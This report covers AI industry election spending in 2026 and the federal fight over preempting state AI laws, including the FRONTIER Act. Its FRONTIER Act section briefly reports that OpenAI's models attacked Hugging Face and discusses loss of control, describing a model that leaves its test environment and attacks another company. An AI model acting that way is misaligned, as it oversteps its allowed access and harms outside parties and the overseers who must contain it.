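Nathan Leamer, a former vice president of Targeted Victory, runs Build American AI. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reported that the non-profit's legal president had also been a managing director at Targeted Victory, and that the non-profit sends candidates a questionnaire about AI policy. Transformer thought the group might use the answers to score candidates, as a crypto group had done.

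Moffatt and Vlasto present the network as a supporter of regulation, as long as it is national. Their spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Reuters that they wanted members of Congress who would advance a "strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework". The group also opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Build American AI more explicitly opposes state-level regulation and has urged Congress to adopt a White House framework that would preempt state AI laws, as Common Dreams reported in *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s*. The network wants what the 2025 debate called ceiling preemption, and it has been much clearer about what states should stop doing than about what developers should have to do.

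The network's support for both parties drew criticism early on. In October 2025 a person "familiar with Trump's thinking" told NBC News that it was "a slap in the face" for the industry to fund a group run by a former Schumer aide. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* suggested that this warning had worked, because one of the network's first two television advertisements, in December, praised a "Trump Conservative" in Texas and the other attacked a Democrat. Two advertisements are weak evidence, and the network later spent heavily on Democrats too.

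### How much of the $125 million arrived

Press reports have put Leading the Future's resources at $100 million, $125 million or more than $140 million, often without distinguishing pledges from payments. FEC records support a lower figure.

| Sum | What it measures |
|---|---|
| More than $100 million | Promises at the launch in August 2025 |
| $125 million | What the network said it raised in the second half of 2025 |
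| More than $140 million | Later press totals |
| $50.3 million | What the main super PAC reported raising directly in 2025 |
| $75 million | Gifts from Andreessen Horowitz, its founders and the Brockmans, in FEC records by October 2026 |
| About $69 million | Election spending by October 26, 2026, plus cash on hand |

Two pledges made up most of the launch figure. Popular Information counted $50 million from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and another $50 million from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025, according to HR NEWS. Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million. If the Brockmans paid all of that before the end of 2025, these gifts account for nearly all of the $50.3 million in the main committee's filing. By October 2026 the two founders and their firm had given a combined $50 million, fulfilling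 their pledge. The Brockmans had paid half of theirs and dropped the rest in September, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

The announced $125 million is about $50 million more than the $75 million in receipts. The network said it entered 2026 with $70 million in cash, which is more than its main committee had raised in total, so part of the announced money must have been held by Build American AI or another committee, or have consisted of promises. The Intercept's analysis of FEC data puts the network's spending at about $27 million in the primaries and $7.4 million on general-election races by October 26. The network still reported $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Spending and cash together come to about $69 million, which is roughly consistent with $75 million in receipts after some overheads,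 but far short of $125 million. The other $50 million could still have been raised, but if so, most of it probably went to Build American AI, whose accounts are not public in the same way.

Other known donors are the investors Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, and Ron Conway. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000 through a separate entity.

None of the money in FEC records came from OpenAI as a company. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) named OpenAI among the backers at the launch, and many headlines since have called the network "OpenAI-linked" or "OpenAI-backed". OpenAI says the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity, and campaign finance law treats the donations as theirs because the money was their own.

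It settles less about whether OpenAI's conduct matched its public support for oversight. Lehane, then OpenAI's head of global affairs, took part in the talks before the launch, and Wired reported that he had advised Brockman on political spending, which Brockman described as serving OpenAI's mission. A company's president who gives to a cause on the advice of its chief political strategist isn't acting as an ordinary private citizen. But OpenAI's staff and board had no vote on the gift, and a personal donation can express views that colleagues reject. The fairest description is that OpenAI gave the network no money, but at least two of its senior people were involved in it. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc., which has many aims besides AI.

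Reuters' $50 million figure for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in OpenAI, combines the firm's gifts with its founders' personal gifts. The distinction matters little here because the founders control the firm, and both the firm and its founders have campaigned against state AI laws since SB 1047.

### Meta's committees for state races

Meta spends its own corporate money, mainly on state elections. In August 2025 it announced a California committee called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, or META California. In September it added the American Technology Excellence Project, a super PAC for its work in other states. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta had set up two more, Forge the Future Project for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats, and that the four together had an initial budget of about $65 million. They started in Texas and Illinois.

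Because Meta alone funds its super PACs, a voter who looks up one of them and follows the transfers between them will find the company itself, rather than an executive who may or may not have been acting for it. Meta therefore disclosed its role more plainly than the donors to any non-profit did. But its spending was harder to add up, because much of what it spent on state races appears only in state records.

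Supporting state legislators also costs less than supporting members of Congress. A few hundred thousand dollars can be a large share of all spending in a state assembly race but a tiny share in a US Senate race. Meta's $65 million could therefore affect far more state races than federal ones. Meta is also concerned about a wider range of state laws than OpenAI or Anthropic, including laws on children and social media, so its committees can't be read as a response to SB 53 or the RAISE Act alone.

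### Public First Action and Anthropic

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded the 501(c)(4) non-profit Public First Action in 2025 in response to Leading the Future. It supports transparency duties for frontier developers and export controls on advanced chips, and it opposes preemption of state AI laws. It works with three super PACs, of which Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First supports both. Leading the Future has a similar structure, but a super PAC collects most of its known money, while in Public First Action's network the non-profit does.

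Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. By September the group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic's share, about $40 million, was all company money. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own, according to The Intercept. The remaining $39 million or so came from other donors, most of whom the public can't identify. They may include people who work at AI companies, foundations or wealthy supporters of AI safety. Scripps called Public First Action a super PAC, but as a 501(c)(4) it doesn't report its receipts to the FEC, so the $80 million figure presumably comes from statements by the group and its donors.

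Anthropic later clarified that its February gift could not pay for election advertisements, but the gift still made more of them possible by freeing up other money. Suppose a group has $20 million from a donor who forbids election advertising and $20 million from donors who set no conditions. It can pay for its staff, research and issue campaigns from the first sum and spend all of the second on elections. Without the restricted gift, it would have had to pay those costs from the unrestricted money.

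Anthropic gave company money to a group whose aims match positions it had already taken on SB 53 and the moratorium. It announced the donation, but the group keeps most of its donors secret. Brockman, by contrast, gave his own money to a group that names its donors and opposes the kind of state law that OpenAI later said it could accept.

Another group, Guardrails Alliance, formed specifically to oppose Leading the Future and also spends on races. Supporters of stricter rules have still had less money overall than their opponents, including Meta's committees. Both sides trail the crypto industry, which had spent over $200 million in the same election cycle by October, according to Truthout's *The Tech Oligarchs Have Captured Washington*.

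### Employee PACs and a California ballot measure

A company may not give its own money to a federal candidate, but it may set up a traditional PAC, pay the PAC's administrative costs and collect voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year from each eligible employee. The PAC can then give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. Google, Meta and Microsoft have had such PACs for years, and Anthropic registered its first, AnthroPAC, in April 2026. If 100 Anthropic employees gave the maximum, the PAC would collect only $500,000 a year, one fortieth of the company's first gift to Public First Action. The advantage of a traditional PAC is that direct gifts to candidates tend to get a company's lobbyists into fundraising events.

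OpenAI put company money into one campaign, in California, where voters can pass laws directly and companies can give unlimited amounts to committees promoting a ballot measure. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, merged two competing proposals for rules on chatbots and minors. Press reports put OpenAI's commitment at $10 million. A state filing by OpenAI (2026) lists a committee whose name begins "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI". The $61 billion figure on the form appears to be the stake of OpenAI's holding company in the subsidiary that filed it, not a donation.

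The measure concerned children's use of chatbots, not catastrophic risk, so it is poor evidence of OpenAI's view of laws such as SB 53. It does show that the company was willing to spend money supporting a state AI law when it could help write the text.

| Committee | Kind | Known money | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, with Think Big and American Mission | Super PACs | $75 million from the largest donors | Andreessen Horowitz, its founders, the Brockmans |
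| Build American AI | Non-profit | Not public | Mostly unknown |
| Meta's four committees | Super PACs and state committees | About $65 million planned | Meta |
| Public First Action and its super PACs | 501(c)(4) with super PACs | About $80 million | About half Anthropic, $1 million Amodei, the rest mostly unnamed |
| AnthroPAC | Traditional PAC | Small | Anthropic employees |
| Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition | California ballot committee | About $10 million promised | OpenAI |

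Google and Microsoft are not among the known large donors to any of these groups. Elon Musk is one of the country's biggest political donors, but he gives mainly to Republican committees with aims far beyond AI, so his donations don't show xAI's position on state safety laws.

### One dollar, from donor to advertisement

A dollar that Greg Brockman gives to Leading the Future can end up helping to pay for a television advertisement about a Democratic House candidate.

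1. Leading the Future reports the gift to the FEC with Brockman's name, the date and the amount.
2. It transfers the dollar to Think Big, and both committees report the transfer.
3. Think Big pays a company called Lantern Production Consultants, and reports the payment, its purpose and the candidate it concerns.
4. Lantern pays whoever writes, films and places the advertisement. The FEC record contains nothing about these payments.

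The donors can be identified, but the spending can be traced only as far as the suppliers. Lantern and Summit Ridge Media Group, which serves American Mission, are both shell companies. Bot Mutiny, citing The Intercept, reported that Leading the Future has sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. That is most of what the network has spent on elections. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a non-profit that works on election law, complained to the FEC that this arrangement hides the real recipients.

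Even when voters know who paid for an advertisement, who made it matters because super PACs are banned from coordinating with candidates. One sign of coordination is that a super PAC and a candidate use the same consultant, who can pass plans between them. If a Delaware company's name appears in place of the consultant's, outsiders cannot check for this. The network's best defence is that committees commonly report only the firm they pay directly and do not have to list every subcontractor. That defence is strong if Lantern does substantial work itself, but weak if it only passes money along.

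If a wealthy individual gives money to Public First Action for its general work, and Public First Action passes it to Jobs and Democracy, a voter who looks up the resulting advertisement can trace the money only as far as Public First Action. The public knows about Anthropic's money because Anthropic announced it.

A gift to Build American AI can be even harder to trace. Wired reported in May 2026 that the group was paying social media influencers to present Chinese AI as a threat. In June the Midas Project, the watchdog group that OpenAI had subpoenaed, connected Build American AI to accounts with false personas, including JonathanDoomer, which posed as an AI critic with pro-China views and posted memes promoting violence against AI. Build American AI did not deny the connection in its statement that the accounts were not a "core part" of its strategy. Such posts need not appear in FEC reports,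 and viewers may not know that money was involved.

"Dark money" is a misleading term for Leading the Future's super PACs because their donors are public, though many critics use it for all of this spending. The term does fit Build American AI and the half of Public First Action's budget that didn't come from Anthropic.

### Why most advertisements did not mention AI

In December 2025, Leading the Future ran an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress in Texas, describing him as a "Trump Conservative" who knew how to win a fight and supported investment in American technology to "defeat China". It did not mention AI, and viewers could not have learned from it that the AI industry had paid for it or what the industry hoped Gober would do in Congress.

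The first advertisement against Bores did discuss AI, claiming that his RAISE Act would let "dysfunctional bureaucrats" regulate it and would "crush innovation". The advertisement also claimed that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto founder convicted of fraud, were backing Bores. Popular Information found this inaccurate because Bores had received donations from people in the effective altruism movement, which Bankman-Fried had once supported, but not from groups Bankman-Fried was funding.

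Attacking Bores over AI turned out to be risky. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reported that he was not close to leading the field at the time, and that the attack gave him attention and something to campaign on. A poll for the public relations firm Edelman that month found that only 32 percent of Americans were confident about AI and 17 percent wanted to see more of it in everyday life. Opposition from an AI company's allies is not a good argument against a candidate to such voters. By May 2026 the Washington Post was reporting on a tech industry super PAC that ran advertisements about ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. Bores lost his primary in June.

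Crypto was an easier cause than AI. Few Americans owned any, and most had no strong feelings about it, as Weigel pointed out, so Fairshake avoided the subject. Leading the Future had reason to avoid talking about AI because many voters were hostile to it. AI affects people's jobs, and voters blame data centres for rising electricity bills, as Birnbaum and Allison described in *Data centres to deepfakes*.

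Another, simpler explanation would apply even if AI were popular. The donors want particular people in Congress, and the advertisements only have to get them elected. Polls suggested that AI was not among the issues that decided people's votes, HR NEWS noted, so a skilled campaigner would talk about immigration or prices whatever the donor cared about. Public First Action's side similarly ran an advertisement praising Senator Marsha Blackburn for her work on children's online safety, a far more popular subject than reporting rules for frontier models.

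Running advertisements about other issues weakens the argument that elections decide these questions. If a candidate wins after advertisements about immigration, the result doesn't show whether voters want Congress to override state AI laws. The donors learn the candidate's position from an interview or a questionnaire. Most voters never hear of it, but legislators do. Shortly after Think Big spent its first $118,350 against Bores, Transformer reported that Hochul was considering weakening his bill. No public evidence shows that the spending influenced her, and she had many other reasons to weaken it, including lobbying by trade associations and the wish to match California's law. But any legislator thinking of sponsoring a similar bill could look up how much Think Big spent.

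## Federal preemption after the moratorium failed, November 2025 to December 2026

While Leading the Future was preparing its first advertisements, Republican leaders in the House were looking for another bill that could override state AI laws, and they chose the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so legislators often attach provisions that would fail on their own. In a social media post on November 18, 2025, President Trump called for a single federal standard in place of 50 state ones and suggested putting it in the defence bill. A week later, Build American AI, the non-profit in the Leading the Future network, announced a $10 million campaign for a national standard.

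The plan failed within a few weeks. Dozens of state attorneys general objected, as they had to the moratorium, and in early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that Republicans would look for another bill to put it in. The final defence bill did not preempt state AI laws. OpenAI, Meta and Google had been pressing Congress and the White House to block state regulation since August, but the reporting on that effort predates the plan to use the defence bill and doesn't show what they thought of that plan.

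### Executive Order 14365

Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the order's two most direct threats to the states. The order required the attorney general to set up a litigation task force solely to contest state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the federal broadband (BEAD) money left over after they had paid for building networks. The order asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state AI laws. It told White House advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would spare state laws on child safety and on how state governments buy and use AI.

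None of this repealed a state law. If the task force sued California over SB 53, it would have to persuade a judge that the Constitution or an existing federal law forbids the state's requirements, and SB 53 would stay in force until then. No federal statute sets rules for frontier safety frameworks, so SB 53 has little federal law to conflict with. The task force could still argue that California was regulating business in other states, but the Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in small pens even though most of the farmers were in other states. The task force would probably have a stronger claim that forcing a company to publish its safety plans violates free speech. SB 53's duties took effect on schedule three weeks after Trump signed the order.

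The broadband condition repeated an idea that Senator Ted Cruz had failed to get through the Senate in July. States can argue that Congress set the programme's terms and a president can't add new ones. But even a weak threat can work, because legislatures have to weigh the cost of a lawsuit and the possible loss of funding before anyone tests the order in court.

Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote on December 15 that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". He was right about the order's legal effect. The order came closest to Google's March 2025 request for preemption of any state law affecting frontier models, but it could not preempt those laws. It also had the flaw that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had found in the moratorium, because it targeted state rules without replacing them with a federal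 one.

### Utah, Colorado and Connecticut

The administration's influence on state legislatures was more visible than its success in court. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House and a former Google sales manager, had written HB 286, a bill much like SB 53. It used the same threshold of 10^26 operations and placed its heaviest duties on companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, which would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Unlike SB 53, it would also have required a child protection plan for large chatbots that minors were likely to use.

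In a letter on February 12, 2026, the White House told the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. The letter probably mattered, since Utah's Republican leaders had few other reasons to abandon the bill. The White House proposed no amendments in the letter, although HB 286 resembled a law that Anthropic had endorsed and that OpenAI and Meta had accepted after it passed. Fiefia, the bill's sponsor, then beat a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5 percent of the vote.

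Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as hiring, loans and housing. It placed duties on companies that build or use such systems. xAI sued to stop it, and so did the Justice Department. Before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a version based mainly on giving people notice, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14. EPIC complained that the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

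The outcome can't be credited to the lawsuits alone, since Polis had voiced doubts about the act when he signed it in 2024 and legislators had already postponed its start. Still, xAI was unusual among the six companies in fighting a state AI law in court under its own name. This doesn't contradict Elon Musk's support for SB 1047, which concerned catastrophes, not discrimination.

CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a hearing in March, and on May 7 it asked Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, to veto the bill. It warned of a "fragmented regulatory environment", a version of the patchwork argument. Lamont signed the bill anyway, Broadband Breakfast reported.

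### The White House framework and the FTC

The White House published its legislative framework on March 20, 2026. It asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" but, like the order, had no legal force. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, welcomed its emphasis on American leadership and warned that an overly restrictive approach "may invite legal challenge". Because his warning concerns federal rules, it suggests that CCIA is worried about how strict AI rules are, not only about differences between states.

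On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's 2024 act is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Colorado had already replaced that act.

The executive order supplied the reasoning for the FTC's proposed policy statement. Suppose a state makes a lender adjust accurate predictions of who will repay a loan so that approvals even out between groups. Under the order's theory, the adjusted predictions are less truthful, so the state is forcing the lender to deceive people, which federal law forbids. A court might accept this in some discrimination cases, but it would have to decide for itself, because a policy statement only gives an agency's reading of the law. The theory barely applies to SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, since publishing a safety plan does not change a model's answers.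 EPIC told the FTC on July 31 that the agency had no authority to preempt state law. In late November the statement was still a proposal, and Broadband Breakfast listed as an open question whether the FTC's theory or the task force would produce a court ruling before Congress passed a statute.

### The Great American AI Act draft, June 2026

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with two more members from each party. It was the first serious attempt to combine preemption with binding federal duties on frontier developers. A few days earlier, Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

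The draft would have made developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models. Violations could cost a company up to $1 million a day. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the draft would make CAISI permanent and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reported that the draft also protected whistleblowers and provided for independent verification organisations, which check developers' safety work.

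In return, states would have lost, for three years, the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. They would have kept laws on how people use AI and laws that apply to everyone. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concluded that rules on companion chatbots would survive but that the three state laws on frontier developers might not. Trahan's office said in an explanatory document, quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that states could still enforce the federal version. It also said the draft would preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

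Groups that favour regulation liked the draft's duties but objected to its preemption of state laws. Brad Carson of Public First Action, speaking as president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption clause a "generational mistake" that made federal rules a maximum rather than a minimum. Americans for Responsible Innovation also ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but said that it did not justify overriding the states. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, wrote that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize" the clause in court. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called the draft the best federal frontier safety framework yet, but net-negative because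 of its preemption (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*).

Carson overstated the clause's reach when he said it would stop states from addressing emerging harms, because it did not affect laws on the use of AI. But the state lawmakers had identified a weakness in it. If a state banned chatbots from encouraging self-harm, the easiest way for a developer to comply might be to train the model differently. Its lawyers could then call the ban a regulation of development, even though it concerns how people use the chatbot.

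The draft also exposed a tension between Anthropic's public position and its spending. In 2025 Amodei had said that a federal transparency standard could supersede state laws, which is close to the bargain that Obernolte and Trahan offered. Yet Anthropic's February gift went to Public First Action, which opposes such preemption, so the gift supported a harder line than Amodei had taken in public. A company can fund a group without sharing all of its positions, and a strong opponent of preemption may help a company negotiate better terms for accepting it.

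### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the frontier part of the draft and introduced it on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face earlier that month. In the release from Trahan's office, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. The dollar thresholds cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates. Developers in the upper two tiers also have the duties of the tier below.

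| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially changed model; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
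| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Keep a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The bill's spending test would cover companies that state laws do not. A start-up that earned $60 million over three years while spending $1.2 billion on AI would count as large under the bill, but SB 53's main duties would not apply to it because its revenue is far below $500 million a year. The spending test partly answers the trade associations' complaint that SB 53's revenue threshold ignores small companies with dangerous models.

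The bill would require every large developer to hire an auditor to check whether it has followed its own framework. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards are good enough. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the verifiers and set minimum requirements for frameworks, which SB 53 lacks.

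The verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether the plan is adequate. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then restrict or suspend the model, including its use inside the company. A first order lapses after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. No state law on frontier models gives an official this power.

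A developer passes the verifier's test if the expected benefits of its model outweigh the expected catastrophic harm. The test can therefore allow risks that most people would want reduced before release. For example, a model that is expected to produce $50 billion of benefits and has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage would pass, because the expected damage is $10 billion. SB 1047's ban on "unreasonable" risk would have let a court ask whether a cheap safeguard could have lowered the risk.

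The bill would also make verifiers immune from liability for catastrophic harm unless they engaged in willful misconduct, so they would have little to fear from lawsuits. The developer chooses and pays the verifier. The main check on verifiers is therefore their licence, which the Under Secretary must revoke if models they approved turn out not to meet the standard. How well this works depends on how the Under Secretary, who answers to whichever administration is in office, uses that power.

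The federal bill is much clearer about incidents than SB 53, which left it uncertain whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model as an incident, even if nobody is hurt. It does not define "loss of control", but a model that leaves its test environment and attacks another company would be hard to describe otherwise. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day counts separately, so publishing a framework 30 days late could cost a developer up to $30 million.

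### The three areas closed to the states

Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, all concerned with catastrophic risk: disclosure of safety practices and test results, third-party audits, and incident reports. Unlike the June draft, the introduced text sets no three-year limit, so the bar would last until Congress changed it. State attorneys general could choose to receive reports and enforce the federal rules. Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

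The clause is much narrower in scope than the June draft. It does not preempt laws that apply to everyone, rules for companies that use AI, protections for minors, or state procurement rules. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because whistleblowing isn't one of the three areas it preempts.

Under the bill's wording, a state could arguably still ban the release of a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, as SB 1047 would have done, because such a ban does not require a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. That would be an odd result, since the bill would preempt California's mild transparency law but allow a much harsher one. A developer would argue that a state ban interferes with the Secretary's emergency powers, and a court might agree.

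The word "new" is also ambiguous. If it means new since the federal law, SB 53 would survive, which the sponsors plainly do not intend. If it means duties beyond the federal ones, a state could copy the federal rules and enforce them itself. The bill would also preempt state law before the federal replacements are in place. Section 9 has no delayed effective date, but large developers would get a year to publish their frameworks, and the first verification could come later still. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits, asked Congress to keep state laws until the federal replacements are ready.

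### What happens to a state audit law

A hypothetical state law shows how much the effect of preemption depends on its form. The law requires every frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an outside auditor each year to judge whether its safety framework is adequate. It applies to two companies. The smaller has $800 million in yearly revenue and has spent $4 billion on AI in three years, so it is "large" under the FRONTIER Act. The other has $20 billion in yearly revenue and has spent far more on AI, so it is "very large".

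| Federal measure | The smaller company | The bigger company |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 | Must obey the state law unless a court blocks it | The same |
| June draft | Probably free of the state law for three years, after which it applies again unless Congress extends the bar | The same |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Free of the state law with no end date; a federal auditor checks only whether it follows its framework | Free of the state law with no end date; a licensed verifier judges the framework at least twice a year |
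| Trahan's November version | Must still obey the state law | Probably free of the state law, if the federal check counts as stricter |

The FRONTIER Act improves on the state law for the bigger company by replacing a yearly check with one at least every six months, but it weakens oversight of the smaller company, because nobody outside that company would have to judge whether its framework was adequate.

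The November version would restore that check, but comparing the two laws could be difficult. If the state audit happens only once a year but the state, not the company, picks the auditor, the state law is weaker on frequency but stronger on independence. Someone must decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or one provision at a time, and a developer could spend years in court over that question.

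### Who supported the FRONTIER Act

The narrower preemption won over several critics of the June draft. Bullock called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", although he still wanted changes and thought it would be hard to pass. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which OpenAI had subpoenaed, called it "meaningfully better" than the draft. Both comments appear in *What They're Saying*, a document from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that quotes nine organisations.

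None of the nine is a frontier developer or a technology trade association. This is weak evidence of opposition, because sponsors choose whom to quote and a company may prefer to negotiate in private. The companies' earlier positions suggest where each might object to the bill. Google and Meta had both complained about state rules, but Google had wanted federal evaluations to be voluntary, and this bill makes them compulsory. Anthropic's 2025 proposal did not include audits. In 2023 Microsoft had backed licences for high-risk AI, a stricter requirement than most in the bill, and OpenAI came to support audits during 2026. xAI would face federal duties stricter than most of its duties under SB 53.

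A developer that wanted a single national rule and would accept a demanding one had good reason to support this bill, while one that mainly wanted fewer rules had good reason to prefer the executive order. Public support for H.R. 9925 as introduced would therefore have been better evidence of a developer's motives than another general call for a federal standard.

### Trahan's floor and the new Congress

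The November elections changed the bargaining. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On November 19 Trahan published a new summary of the FRONTIER Act that replaced its preemption clause with floor preemption, which would let more protective state laws stand. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

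Lau and colleagues recount a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on, and Trahan might go ahead without him. His hesitation is understandable because the original bill offered Republicans and the industry one national rule in exchange for audits. The new version expands the audits but lets states go further, so developers would still have to comply with the strictest state's law.

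The change addresses the objections of the critics who ran ads against Trahan, and with a Democratic House the bill no longer needs Obernolte's vote. In the Senate, reaching 60 votes would still take all 56 Democrats and at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. The industry also has little reason to lobby for a federal floor, because it would leave in place the differences between state laws that companies complain about.

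H.R. 9925 will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors must introduce it again. It had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), and it will compete with other proposals. Senator Maria Cantwell, who helped to defeat the moratorium, wants developers to report safety incidents promptly. Scott Wiener, who won a House seat, proposes independently verified safety standards and whistleblower protection. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Companies may come to see the FRONTIER Act as the moderate option compared with that bill. The current Congress is again trying to put AI provisions into the defence bill, but this year they would restrict chip sales to China.

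Schruers, Butler and Fiefia debated preemption in Washington on December 1 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Schruers said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the question was whether the country had a harmonised approach. He wanted lawmakers to define what an audit would measure before requiring one, and suggested using existing international standards. Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections, which would leave fewer conflicts for courts to resolve. Fiefia would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks and leave child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. He also criticised a three-year bar on state laws, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". That limit comes from the June draft, but the FRONTIER Act as introduced has no end date.

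Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, and Schruers doubted that anything Congress passed would be comprehensive. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill in the coming session. Democrats will take full control of six more state governments, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, days before the new Congress meets.

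## AI money in the 2026 elections

The 2026 elections were the first in which AI companies and their investors tried to shape Congress with large election funds. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a count by the writer Molly White (reported in Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Most of that money came from Leading the Future and its rival Public First, which Anthropic helps fund. Both networks spent mainly in party primaries, where voters often know little about the candidates and can't choose between them by party.

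### Texas, North Carolina and Illinois

The first large sums went to the March primaries in three states. In Texas, where retirements and a new district map had opened up many seats, The Texas Tribune found that at least seven candidates for Congress had received more than $2.8 million in support from AI super PACs.

| District | Candidate | Super PAC's network | Amount | Outcome in March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
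| Texas 10th | Chris Gober, Republican | Leading the Future | $747,000 | Won |
| Texas 8th | Jessica Steinmann, Republican | Leading the Future | $511,000 | Won |
| Texas 32nd | Jace Yarbrough, Republican | Leading the Future | almost $130,000 | Won when his runoff opponent withdrew |
| Texas 19th | Tom Sell, Republican | Leading the Future | $579,000 | Runoff |
| Texas 35th | Carlos De La Cruz, Republican | Public First | almost $480,000 | Runoff |
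| Dallas area | Colin Allred, Democrat | Public First | almost $150,000 | Runoff |
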